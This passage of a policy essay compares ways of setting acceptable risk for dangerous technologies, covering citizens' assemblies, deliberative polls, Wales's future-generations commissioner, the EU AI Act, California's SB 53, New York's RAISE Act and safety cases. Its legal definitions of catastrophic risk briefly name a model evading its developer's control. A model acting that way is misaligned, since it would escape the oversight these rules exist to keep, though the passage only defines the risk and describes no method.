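| Citizens choose the ends, an agency the means | Only what citizens decide to treat as an end | The aims and their order of priority |
| An agency sets a default, the legislature can override it | The rule that applies until the legislature acts | Whether to replace the rule, and with what |
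| Citizens chosen by lot deliberate | Any limits that bind the assembly in advance | The recommendation, once members know the facts |

### A minimum, an aim or a default

Over 40 years, the £14 million design would prevent about 1.8 more deaths than the cheapest one, at a cost of £2.2 million each. That is more than twice the value of about £1 million that HSE used for preventing a death, so a city that only added up willingness to pay would keep the cheapest design. If rights set a minimum level of safety, such as HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000, the city has to reject the cheapest design. Residents can then choose between the other two. They would probably choose the £14 million design, because the safest one costs about £89 million for each further death it prevents.

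This combination works quickly because the limit is set before anyone proposes a depot. Its weak point is the risk estimate. A company that can't change the limit can still pay for a study that puts the risk of its cheap design at 1 in 12,000, so the city needs engineers who don't depend on the company. Where nobody can estimate the risk well, as with much of frontier AI, the limit rules nothing out unless the law requires developers to prove that their products meet it.

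In the second combination, which is Christiano's division of labour, citizens state their aims and experts work out how to achieve them. The city's voters might say that the neighbours' safety comes first and low fares second. But they haven't said how safe is safe enough, so the agency has to decide whether 1 in 20,000 is acceptable before it can consider fares. Companies have most influence at this stage, because few residents read technical consultations. Dividing the work this way also lets the agency and the voters blame each other if the depot explodes, and it doesn't protect the neighbours if voters put low fares first.

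The third combination lets a majority remove the neighbours' protection, but only in public. Under a 1996 law, the US Congress can overturn a new federal rule by a simple majority in each house if the president agrees. In November 2000 OSHA issued a rule against repetitive strain and similar injuries at work. Congress overturned it four months later, and the law barred OSHA from issuing a substantially similar rule without new legislation. In Canada's milder version, a legislature can set aside certain constitutional rights, including the right to life, for up to five years at a time. Voters will usually have had an election before the legislature has to renew the override.

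An agency's default takes effect without waiting for politicians, and legislators who override it must put their names to the decision. That makes quiet lobbying harder, at least in the legislature. But the agency controls the agenda, because legislators vote on the rule it wrote and rarely vote at all. In the first 20 years of the 1996 law, Congress used its power to override a rule once. A constitution could join the first and third combinations by letting the legislature relax the agency's rule, but not beyond the limit set by rights. For the depot, the city council could then replace a £30 million default with the £14 million design but not with the cheapest one.

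### Choosing citizens by lot

The fourth combination, a citizens' assembly, gives a few people time to form better preferences, whereas the first three use the preferences people already have. The assembly's members are chosen by lot, and they learn about a subject, discuss it and make recommendations. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes in detail one that the centre, part of a Swiss technical university, held with the University of Geneva in November 2025.

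The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who filled in a questionnaire, 177 were willing to give up four days, and the organisers chose 40 of them by weighted lottery. About 49% of the volunteers had a degree, compared with 44% of all respondents. The final 40 included 15 graduates. To get that result, each graduate who volunteered would have needed about a 17% chance of selection and each other volunteer about 28%, ignoring the other characteristics the organisers were balancing.

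Weighting can only correct for characteristics that organisers measure. About 1 in 40 of the people invited volunteered, and people who work at weekends or dislike universities probably did not, whatever their age and education. The assembly is also small. If the public is evenly divided on a proposal, 24 or more of 40 randomly chosen people will favour it about 13% of the time. A 60% majority in such an assembly is therefore weak evidence that most citizens would agree, and its members' reasons may be more useful to a regulator than their votes.

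On the first day, the members heard a lecture on how AI works and what it needs, and then questioned two members of parliament. On the second day, they heard from more experts and grouped their concerns into eight clusters. On the third, they cut these to five issues and set objectives for each. On the last, they drafted proposals, voted on which to keep, and watched on a large screen as the organisers edited the wording.

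The members asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical practice, a label for work made by humans, and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also wanted more money for sports clubs and theatres, so that people would keep meeting each other. These are reasonable proposals, but none specifies how much risk of catastrophe a regulator should accept. In the survey beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. In their preamble, the members called for limits on what AI systems may decide by themselves, but they didn't say where those limits should be.

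### Who asks the question

The Swiss members chose their own issues, so nobody could steer them with a loaded question. But this also meant they spent little time on the question a safety regulator most needs answered.

A deliberative poll has the opposite problem, because participants can choose only among the policies on a set list. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method in the 1980s, and *DeliberationBench* (2026) sets out the steps. Organisers poll a random sample on the listed policies, give them balanced materials, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts who disagree. Then they poll the same people again. This produces percentages from before and after the discussion, and participants don't have to agree on a text. But the result is hypothetical, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points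 out, because it shows what the public would think under conditions that most of the public never experiences.

In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, for *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, gathered 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado to discuss the proposals in Colorado's law on automated decisions. The lab compared them with control groups, which lets researchers separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of that month's news. The larger sample also makes a misleading majority unlikely. If the public is evenly split, 60% or more of 202 randomly chosen people will favour a policy only about 1 time in 500. But Colorado's legislators set the agenda by writing the law, which doesn't cover generative AI.

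A regulator could get an answer to her own question without controlling the whole agenda. She might ask an assembly to choose a yearly risk limit between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, but let members add options or reject the range. She might also let a panel of the industry's critics and defenders veto the briefing.

### How far opinions move

*DeliberationBench* reports that researchers often find large changes in average opinion after deliberation, and that the two sides sometimes move closer together on complicated policies. On AI, the clearest shift found so far has been towards a more favourable view. In a controlled experiment by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, summarised in Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, people who had learned about particular uses of AI in official decisions became more supportive of those uses. The Swiss members also reported a more favourable view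 of AI on average by the end, a statistically significant change.

Participants may have lost fears that rested on ignorance, or they may have been swayed by several days of listening to people who like AI. The Swiss members rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but beginners can't easily notice what a lecture has left out. The lecturer also worked for the centre that organised and helped fund the event. Organisers could test whether the speakers influenced the results by having critics brief half of the groups first and comparing the two halves.

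South Korea used a deliberative poll in 2017 to decide whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors. Among participants who took a side, support for resuming construction was 57% at the start and 59% after a final three-day session. The bigger change was in the share of participants who were undecided, which fell from more than a third to almost none. The government accepted the result and resumed construction.

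All this took about three months, and some researchers hope to save time by simulating the participants. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports a test of this on the Korean poll, with AI agents built from the records of real survey respondents. After three rounds of debate, most of the agents that took a side chose to halt construction in all four sets of simulated results. A government that relied on these results would have cancelled the reactors that the real panel wanted to finish.

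### What governments do with the answer

South Korea's government had promised in advance to respect the outcome, but few assemblies get such a promise. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale for how much power an authority has handed over to citizens. At level 0 the authority decides alone. At level 1 citizens advise on a question the authority chose, and the authority interprets their answer as it likes. At level 2 the citizens' decision takes effect unless the authority vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance. From level 3 the authority can't veto the result. At level 4 certain events also trigger a new process automatically, and at level 5 citizens also control when and how such processes happen.

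Most work on AI has stayed at level 1. No government commissioned the Swiss assembly, and its organisers offer the proposals as a basis for political reflection. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that about 150 EU citizens, after a three-month process that covered AI among other topics, gave the European Commission 23 recommendations. The Commission said these would "inform" its work, which does not commit it to adopting any of them. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee on AI recommended a citizens' assembly in its first interim report. According to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the committee repeated the recommendation in June 2026, and its vice-chair was still calling on the government to set up the assembly.

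Promising a citizens' assembly more influence than it will get can backfire. President Macron told France's Citizens' Convention on Climate that he would pass its proposals on "without filter", then immediately rejected three of the 149, and his government and parliament weakened many others. Members had given up several weekends because they relied on that promise, and many felt cheated.

Level 3 isn't obviously better. Voters can remove a legislator who sets a reckless limit, but not the 40 members of an assembly that met for two weekends and disbanded. Ovadya and colleagues also warn that a binding process can lock in a bad decision if its members were badly informed or unrepresentative. For safety requirements, level 2 seems about right. The assembly's limit would take effect after, say, six months unless the legislature voted for another one and published its reasons. Legislators would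 remain answerable to voters and couldn't block the assembly's limit by doing nothing.

### A global consultation run by AI companies

The political theorist Landemore proposes a much larger process in her 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She says that a global citizens' assembly would be the best way to decide what AI is for, but that there may not be time for one, so she suggests three tiers. First, AI companies would use their models to interview huge numbers of people about what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, this would produce a draft "constitution" for AI that shows regional differences. Next, people would discuss and correct the draft together online, with AI systems as facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that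 could ratify, amend or replace the text.

The companies can do the interviewing. In 2025, Anthropic's AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Anthropic users in 159 countries within a week. Another advantage of Landemore's plan is that a slower tier can overrule a faster one, so the faster tier's text is available if time runs out before the slower tier can produce a better one.

Landemore acknowledges that the people interviewed might not represent humanity, which would limit the first draft's legitimacy, though she notes that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women and later generations corrected them. She also acknowledges that the models are biased, citing a comparison by The Economist of 25 AI models with surveys from 88 countries, which found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. If one company's model wrote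 the summary, outsiders would have no independent record to check it against. Landemore thinks a debate between several models would leave more of a record, but concedes that a few companies would still control them all.

Using AI may also drive away the people who trust it least. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports that people are less willing to take part in a discussion when they learn that AI will help run it, and that their attitude to AI affects how they react. The first two tiers would therefore tend to lose sceptics, many of whom presumably want stricter rules, and companies could treat their absence as public support. Surveying a representative sample by post or telephone would reduce the problem but make the process much slower.

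Industry already plays a large part in this field. Meta has sponsored forums on generative AI, and Stanford FSI reports that DoorDash and Microsoft have joined Stanford's industry-wide forum on AI agents. A sponsor can shape the result by choosing the questions, even if each question is fair. For example, it can ask how a chatbot should behave but not whether to release it. It can also choose which answers to use. In 2023 Anthropic and a partner organisation collected principles for an AI model from about 1,000 Americans and trained a research model on them. According to Ovadya and colleagues, the company used one of the resulting clauses to train a released model.

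Landemore compares the constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments face some consequences for ignoring. She doesn't claim the constitution would be legally binding. Regulators could use such a text to learn which aims people share across countries. It couldn't replace national limits on risk, because somebody has to be able to fine companies that exceed them.

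### Deciding before an emergency

An assembly could decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency, such as an AI system disabling hospital computers. It could not meet quickly enough to manage the emergency itself. Working out what had gone wrong would also take specialists, and some of the details might help other attackers. The assembly might let a regulator order a company to switch off a model for 72 hours without going to court, but require the regulator to publish the reasons within two weeks and forbid reading users' private conversations. After the emergency, a second assembly could review whether the regulator had followed these rules.

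This deals with the problem of speed and also guards against what Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, call the "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use a crisis to strengthen their own power. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and such measures often outlast the emergency. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after the researchers allowed for the size of the disaster. This is evidence against the assumption that more power always means more safety, though it doesn't prove that the powers did harm, because weak governments may both rely on them more and save fewer people.

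An assembly can't foresee every emergency, so its rules won't always fit the one officials face. It could let officials exceed its limits for a few days if the legislature then votes on what they did. The legislature would also have to turn those limits into law before an emergency, since officials in a crisis have little reason to obey a recommendation.

### Who should study the risks

Cremer and Kemp think public participation should begin earlier, with the research into which catastrophes governments should worry about. They argue that the study of existential risk grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" that few people share. This approach combines the hope that technology will transform human nature, the view that we should maximise total welfare, and a strong form of longtermism. Under an early definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, humanity could live in a fair and sustainable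 society for a billion years and still suffer an existential catastrophe if technology stopped advancing.

Anyone who briefs an assembly should know that misreported risk estimates can slant its agenda before the organisers write any questions. Ord's 1 in 6 estimate for the next century covers more than extinction, but Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists regularly report it as the chance of extinction. Members who heard it that way might accept huge sacrifices to prevent a danger they had misunderstood.

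Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for wider participation. First, humanity's future belongs to everyone, so excluding people's views needs a compelling justification. Second, groups whose members think differently should make better judgements. They base this on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers outperforms a group of the best individuals. Third, ordinary citizens are a safeguard against extreme proposals, because they are unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny gain in the chance of a glorious future. Cremer and Kemp want more varied researchers, and they want assemblies and ordinary citizens to approve policy recommendations.

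Their first and third reasons are good ones for letting citizens decide which risks are worth taking, but the second is a much weaker argument for having citizens estimate those risks. In Hong and Page's model, every problem-solver has some competence, and whenever the group is stuck on an answer that isn't the best, at least one member can improve on it. A random group of citizens asked how easily a pathogen spreads may include nobody who can improve on the group's answer. More varied experts would probably help, but adding them is a different proposal from including citizens.

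Requiring public approval for recommendations would also do harm. The dangers that most need studying are often ones that few people have heard of, and a researcher who had to win over an assembly before speaking to a minister might choose a more popular subject. A minister can hear a researcher's advice and still leave the decision to a public process. Kemp later took a more modest position in *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, where he, Xu and colleagues say that assessments of catastrophic climate risk should be "fed into" open deliberation, which leaves researchers free to say unpopular things.

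Cremer and Kemp also recommend studying how likely a catastrophe is separately from how bad it would be. An assembly could then hear separate estimates of how likely extinction, a billion deaths and a lasting dictatorship are, and decide for itself how much each outcome matters.

### Speaking for people not yet born

None of the four combinations gives future people their own representative, but a few countries have tried to provide one. A 2015 Act requires public bodies in Wales to set long-term goals for well-being. A Future Generations Commissioner advises these bodies and reviews their work, but can't fine anyone or veto a decision. A body that receives the Commissioner's recommendations must take all reasonable steps to follow them unless it has a good reason not to, and must publish its response.

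The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, campaigned against a new motorway near Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. In 2019 the First Minister cancelled it, against a planning inspector's recommendation. He cited its cost and environmental damage, so it is hard to say how much difference she made. In the same year, a High Court judge refused to let parents use the Act to challenge a school closure, describing its duty as deliberately vague and aspirational. The commissioner can force a government to explain itself, but people who think the explanation is poor have little legal remedy.

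Bodies with stronger powers haven't lasted. From 2001, Israel's parliament had a commissioner who could demand information and time to comment on bills, which let him delay them. Parliament didn't replace him when his term ended in 2006, and it later abolished the post. In 2008, Hungary elected a commissioner who could investigate complaints and intervene against environmentally harmful projects. Under a new constitution, the office became a junior post within the general ombudsman's office in 2012 and lost most of its independence. These cases don't prove much, but they suggest that an office that can obstruct a government needs constitutional protection, or the government will abolish or weaken it.

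A commissioner is also unusually hard to hold accountable, since the people she speaks for can't tell her that she has misunderstood them. Industry could exploit this by claiming that any new technology would benefit future generations and that a strict rule would delay those benefits. She might still be useful in the third combination, where she could require the legislature to publish an estimate of the long-term harm before it relaxed an agency's default.

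Assemblies can represent future people without appointing an official to speak for them. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some groups of residents to plan as if they were living there in 2060, while others planned from the present. The 2060 groups favoured more ambitious long-term projects. They had no special knowledge of what people in 2060 will want, but the town could ask all the groups for their reasons.

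## How existing AI rules decide what risk is acceptable

HSE sets a maximum yearly probability of death for workers and for people who live near industrial sites. None of the main AI laws in the EU and the United States sets such a limit. They mostly require developers to manage their risks and let them decide how much risk may remain. The laws differ in what standard they set, who applies it, and whether it rests on public preferences or fundamental values.

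### "As far as possible" or reasonable

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or urgent medical care. In its 2021 proposal, the European Commission required the companies that provide these systems to reduce risks "as far as possible", the phrase that had already caused trouble for medical devices. Fraser and Bello y Villarino found that the medical device rules define this phrase, but the Commission left the definition out of its AI proposal. Under that definition, a company doesn't have to reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance between the device's benefits and its risks.

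Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which emergency patients the doctors see first. Nurses working alone miss 50 urgent cases a year, and the system misses 20. The provider could add three safeguards. A second model that checks the first would catch five of the 20 cases for €100,000 a year. Training the system on much more data would catch one more for €3 million. Sending every doubtful case straight to a doctor would catch ten, but the doctors would then reach 15 other urgent patients too late.

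If "as far as possible" is read literally, the provider has to pay the €3 million, and because the definition is missing, it may even have to add the third safeguard, which does more harm than good. Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer a test of reasonableness from negligence law. A court applying this test considers how likely and how severe the harm would be, what a precaution would cost, and how much the precaution would reduce the usefulness of the activity. Under this test, the provider should add the first safeguard and leave out the other two.

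The strict wording has the advantage of making clear to companies that they can't trade safety for money. It also seems to spare them value judgements, which they would be tempted to make in their own favour. But Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that every company has to stop somewhere, since there is always one more safeguard to add. In practice, medical device makers could show that they had reduced risks as far as possible by using the "state of the art", which in that field seems to mean little more than current good practice in the industry. A standard like this loosens if the industry starts to accept more risk. Google announced in 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it would accept, to avoid losing ground to OpenAI.

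Reasonableness can also be the stricter test. The hospital's system might still overlook 60 urgent cases after the provider had tried everything. The provider could then say that it had reduced the risk as far as possible, but using a system worse than the nurses would be unreasonable.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino would give risk more weight than cost, to stop companies from exaggerating costs. British law does this by requiring every precaution whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate to the risk. They also want regulators and the people affected to help decide what risk is acceptable. Under the Act, a company that follows official technical standards is presumed to comply, and the bodies that write those standards consist largely of industry insiders with little experience of human rights. Campaign groups often lack the money to take part, and some aren't eligible. Fraser and Bello y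 Villarino support paying for these groups to take part and having the Commission issue its own guidance. Both measures would help, but they say little about what should happen when the patients and the provider disagree.

### What the final text says

The final text is a compromise. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which gives the law as of July 2026, providers must reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. That sentence doesn't mention cost, but the article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce, and it calls for "an appropriate balance" in choosing measures. The €3 million safeguard is technically feasible, so a strict reader would say the article requires it, while a lenient one would say that it upsets the balance. Lawyers still disagree about whether the article allows cost-benefit analysis.

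The provider must also make sure that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". The European Parliament had wanted "reasonably judged to be acceptable", and had wanted providers to involve outside experts and stakeholders where relevant, but the final text includes neither change. The article doesn't specify who judges the risk, but in most cases it will be the provider. The Act does call for numbers, because providers must test their systems against "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, but it leaves providers to set those thresholds.

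The article's purpose is to protect "health, safety or fundamental rights", which makes it value-promoting. It does not require a provider to find out what level of risk the public would accept. Orwat and colleagues explain why a company is a poor substitute for a court or legislature here. Before allowing a restriction of someone's rights, a court asks whether it serves the public interest, whereas a provider weighs the harm to other people's rights against its own profits. The provider must tell its customers about the remaining risk, so the hospital will know that the system overlooks 20 urgent cases a year, but the patients may never hear about it.

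According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Separate rules, which already apply, cover the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused, but developers that don't sign must still show that they meet the Act's requirements.

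The Code leaves the acceptable level of risk to the developer. In the text put online by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, signatories commit to "specifying systemic risk acceptance criteria" and to deciding whether their model meets them. They then decide whether to go ahead with developing or releasing it. A developer normally sets these criteria by describing levels of dangerous capability, saying which it would accept, and leaving a margin for error. For example, it might say that it won't release a model that could guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen unless the model's safeguards have withstood a month of attacks by outside testers.

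Another developer could set a different limit. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared the voluntary policies that companies had published by October 2024. Anthropic promised to stop developing and releasing a model if it could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make such a weapon. OpenAI promised not to release such a model but would continue developing it, even though thieves might steal an unreleased model. Both companies have since revised their policies. The Code requires them to justify their criteria, but not to use the same ones.

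The Code is more demanding about methods. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) says that developers will often have to use "at least the state of the art" unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This is close to what HSE calls a technology-based criterion. It requires tests and safeguards as good as the best available, but the remaining risk can still be large, and the principle sets no limit on it.

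### What the Commission can do about a lax developer

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the AI Office can demand information, examine models and require companies to reduce risks. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

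So far the Office has emphasised discussion. In its published answers to questions, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice" and says they would continue after August and perhaps intensify. It has also put in place the staff and procedures it needs for formal enforcement. Before fining a developer, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the company respond, but it can investigate and ask for safeguards before opening a case.

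These powers could change who decides what level of risk is acceptable. Suppose a developer accepts a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a deadly epidemic, and the AI Office orders it to add safeguards because it considers that risk too high. The Office would then be starting to set a limit itself, and other developers would take note. But if the Office persuades the developer privately, the public may never learn what risk either side considered acceptable.

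The Office also needs enough experts to argue with the companies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

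HSE's limit for major industrial sites also refers to 50 people, but it sets a yearly probability of 1 in 5,000, while California's law gives no probability. A model with a 1 in 100 yearly chance of contributing to 60 deaths surely poses a material risk, and one with a 1 in 10 million chance probably doesn't, but the law sets no threshold between these figures. The definition also doesn't cover a model that contributes to 40 deaths in each of ten separate incidents.

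A developer may release a model even if it poses a material risk. A large developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish and follow a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. It can be fined up to $1 million each time it breaks its own rules. Cautious companies therefore have a reason to promise less, because a developer with strict rules can be fined for a lapse that would be legal for one with lax rules.

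A template from METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, combines the requirements of SB 53 and the European Code in a single framework. A company can satisfy much of both with one document because both ask it to describe its own approach. In SB 53, the Californian legislature, which was elected to make such choices, decided which harms were bad enough to need attention but let developers decide what probability of those harms was acceptable. Because developers publish their frameworks, voters can at least see what they chose and demand something stricter.

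New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed the RAISE Act. The bill would have banned developers from releasing a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. A court could have decided that a developer had accepted too much risk, much as Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggest. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026), the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

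Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to undergo an audit, which California doesn't. An audit makes it harder for a developer to claim safeguards it doesn't have. But an auditor who checks a company against its own framework can't object that the framework allows too much risk.

### The White House accord

In September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026).

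These commitments concern how a company supervises itself. A board committee may well be stricter than the managers it oversees, but its members' legal duties are mainly to the company and its shareholders, not to everyone a model could harm. An elected president signed the accord, which gives it some democratic standing, but the signature doesn't give the public a way to object to the level of risk a board accepts.

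### Nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines

Behrens and Özcan studied four older industries in which a mistake can kill many people. In each, a government agency defines what counts as safe enough, and the company has to prove that it meets the definition. They give these examples from the United States:

| Industry | What the agency requires | How the company shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | A yearly chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor, and of a large radioactive release below 1 in 1 million | Safety analysis, which it must keep up to date |
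| Aviation | Critical system failures less than once in a billion flight hours | Technical assessments and safety studies |
| Food | Limits on pesticide residues and on daily intake of chemicals | Registration, compliance with set standards, and inspections |
| Medicines | Benefits to the patient that outweigh the risks | Laboratory and clinical trials |

If 100 reactors were all exactly at the limit, one of them would suffer core damage about once a century, and a large release would happen about once every 10,000 years. Anyone can say that those figures are too high or too low, which nobody can do with a "material" risk.

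The agencies' figures may not be right. Behrens and Özcan report that the American nuclear regulator judged the risk to people near a power station by comparing it with the risk from other ways of producing energy. HSE looked at the dangers of everyday activities such as driving. Both methods, like Starr's, use the risks people put up with as a guide to what they want, and they have the same weaknesses as his.

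Medicine is the only one of the four in which an agency compares risks and benefits for the same person. A patient can read the list of side effects and refuse the drug, but nobody can refuse the risk that a stranger will use an AI model to start an epidemic. Aviation's limit is useful because engineers can test an aircraft part thousands of times and observe how often it fails, and AI lacks that kind of evidence.

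Official limits on risk don't work if companies hide information. American aviation had demanding limits when two Boeing aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing more than 300 people. Investigators found that Boeing hadn't shared critical information about the risks.

Behrens and Özcan concluded in late 2024 that AI had reversed the usual arrangement, because developers defined acceptable risk for themselves and had no duty to show that they had met their own standard. Developers still choose the level of acceptable risk, but they now have some legal duties. In Europe, they must assess their models and can be fined for doing it badly, and in California they must publish their approach and follow it.

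### Safety cases

Several of these industries use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The developer writes it, somebody else reviews it, and a regulator or the company's leaders then decide whether to go ahead. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing, so the burden of proof is on the developer.

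A safety case has four parts. The scope says which model it covers and who will be able to use it. The objective says what the developer has to show. The argument breaks that objective into smaller claims, and the evidence supports each claim. For a new model, the argument might go like this:

1. The model could cause mass deaths only by helping someone to make a weapon or by attacking vital computer networks.
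2. Tests by outside experts show that it can't do either well enough.
3. Small improvements made after release won't change this within a year.
4. So the yearly chance that it will cause an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below the limit.

Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument. It fails once a model has the dangerous skill. The developer must then argue that safeguards will keep people from using the skill, or that the model reliably won't use it. Buhl and colleagues say there are no well-established methods for supporting such arguments. Critics of safety cases in other industries warn that a long report can create false confidence. There is also little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, although the people who work with them mostly think they do.

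The last step in the argument depends on a limit that does not come from the evidence. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues define a risk as unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million or more each year. If a developer shows that the chance for its model is 1 in 1 million, the model fails by a factor of ten. If the limit were 1 in 100,000, the model would pass on the same evidence.

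Buhl and colleagues write that regulators typically set the objective of a safety case, but that developers can also choose it, in which case reviewers should assess the choice. A safety case is therefore a good way to find out whether a model meets a limit, but it doesn't help decide what the limit should be. A reviewer assessing a developer's objective still needs some view of how many deaths are too many.

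### Do developers' own limits satisfy either approach?

If developers set the level of risk, it seems to follow neither public preferences nor fundamental values. Companies do respond to their customers' preferences, because customers who want safe models can buy them and developers who ignore this will lose money. This works for harms to the customer, such as bad medical advice, but it works badly for catastrophes, since most of the victims would be other people.

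A better reply is that voters elected the legislators who decided to let developers set the acceptable level of risk. Congress also delegated a difficult choice when it told the Secretary of Labor to protect workers "as far as feasible". But the Secretary answers to an elected president, has to explain each limit and can lose in court, while a developer answers mainly to its investors. In surveys on who should decide whether AI is safe, most people have preferred governments to companies, so a legislature that leaves the decision to developers can't easily claim to be doing what the public wants.

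Someone who starts from fundamental values will object that developers' limits don't guarantee anyone a minimum of protection. The limits differ between companies, and a company can change its own. The risks they allow also add up. Suppose five developers each accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe that would kill most people in a city. Even if every developer keeps to its limit, the residents can face a total yearly chance of about 1 in 2,000, five times what any of the developers considered acceptable. To protect the residents, someone has to consider the combined risk, for example by setting a total limit and giving each developer a share of it.

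A developer might still choose a risk level that fits one of the approaches, for example by surveying the public or adopting HSE's limit for major accidents. It might even set a stricter limit than a government would dare to. But the residents' protection would then depend on the company's goodwill, and no one would have to answer their complaints if the company later changed its mind.

The criticism applies less to the European Code than to the American laws, because the AI Office can reject a developer's criteria. It would apply even less if the Office published its reasons for each rejection.

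### The defence from regulators' ignorance

The strongest defence of the present rules is that regulators don't know enough to do better. Buhl and colleagues say that expertise is concentrated in AI companies, which learn about new models first and know things that are hard to convey in a report. Models change quickly, so a detailed rule may be out of date before it takes effect. A bad rule can also make things worse by forcing every developer to use the same inadequate test.

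This is a good reason to let developers choose their methods, but a much weaker reason to let them choose the acceptable level of risk, because someone can know how a model works without knowing how many deaths are acceptable. Buhl and colleagues recommend safety cases to regulators largely because the regulator can set an objective and let the developer meet it in whatever way suits the model.

In practice, it's hard to separate the level of acceptable risk from the methods used to assess it. Suppose a regulator limits the yearly chance that a model will contribute to an epidemic with 1,000 or more deaths to 1 in 100,000. A developer has to turn this limit into something it can test, such as how much the model improves a would-be attacker's chance of making a pathogen. If 100 people a year would try, and one success in ten would lead to such an epidemic, the model may give each of them at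 most a 1 in 1 million chance of success. If only one person a year would try, the model may give that person a 1 in 10,000 chance. A developer that assumes one attacker instead of 100, without saying so, can accept a test result 100 times worse under the same official limit.

A regulator who can't check such assumptions can't enforce the limit it sets. But others know more than the developer about some of them. The developer's engineers can measure how much the model helps attackers, but intelligence services are better placed to estimate how many people want to start an epidemic, and epidemiologists know the most about how a pathogen would spread. The regulator could supply official assumptions about attackers and epidemics and let the developer supply the rest.

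Where even rough estimates are impossible, the regulator could begin by requiring information. Buhl and colleagues suggest that governments might first ask for safety cases without having the power to block a release, and add that power if the evidence shows a serious danger. That would let officials learn before they had to set a limit. It would also expose the public to whatever level of risk developers chose in the meantime, so it makes more sense while the models can do only limited harm. A developer shouldn't benefit much from claiming not to know the risk. If it can't say whether its own threshold allows a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 1 million chance of catastrophe, it has no basis for calling the risk acceptable.

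## A worked comparison: one AI safety requirement under each approach

Suppose a legislature is considering a safety requirement that would make the developer of a single AI system test it more thoroughly and control who can use it. All the figures in the table are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and they are not evidence of how dangerous any real system is.

| Assumption | Figure |
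|---|---|
| Population | 330 million people in 130 million households |
| Harm | One event that kills 1 million people in the country |
| Yearly chance without the rule | 1 in 1,000 |
| Yearly chance with the rule | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cost of the rule | $15 billion a year |
| Value of a statistical life | $12 million |

### Following preferences

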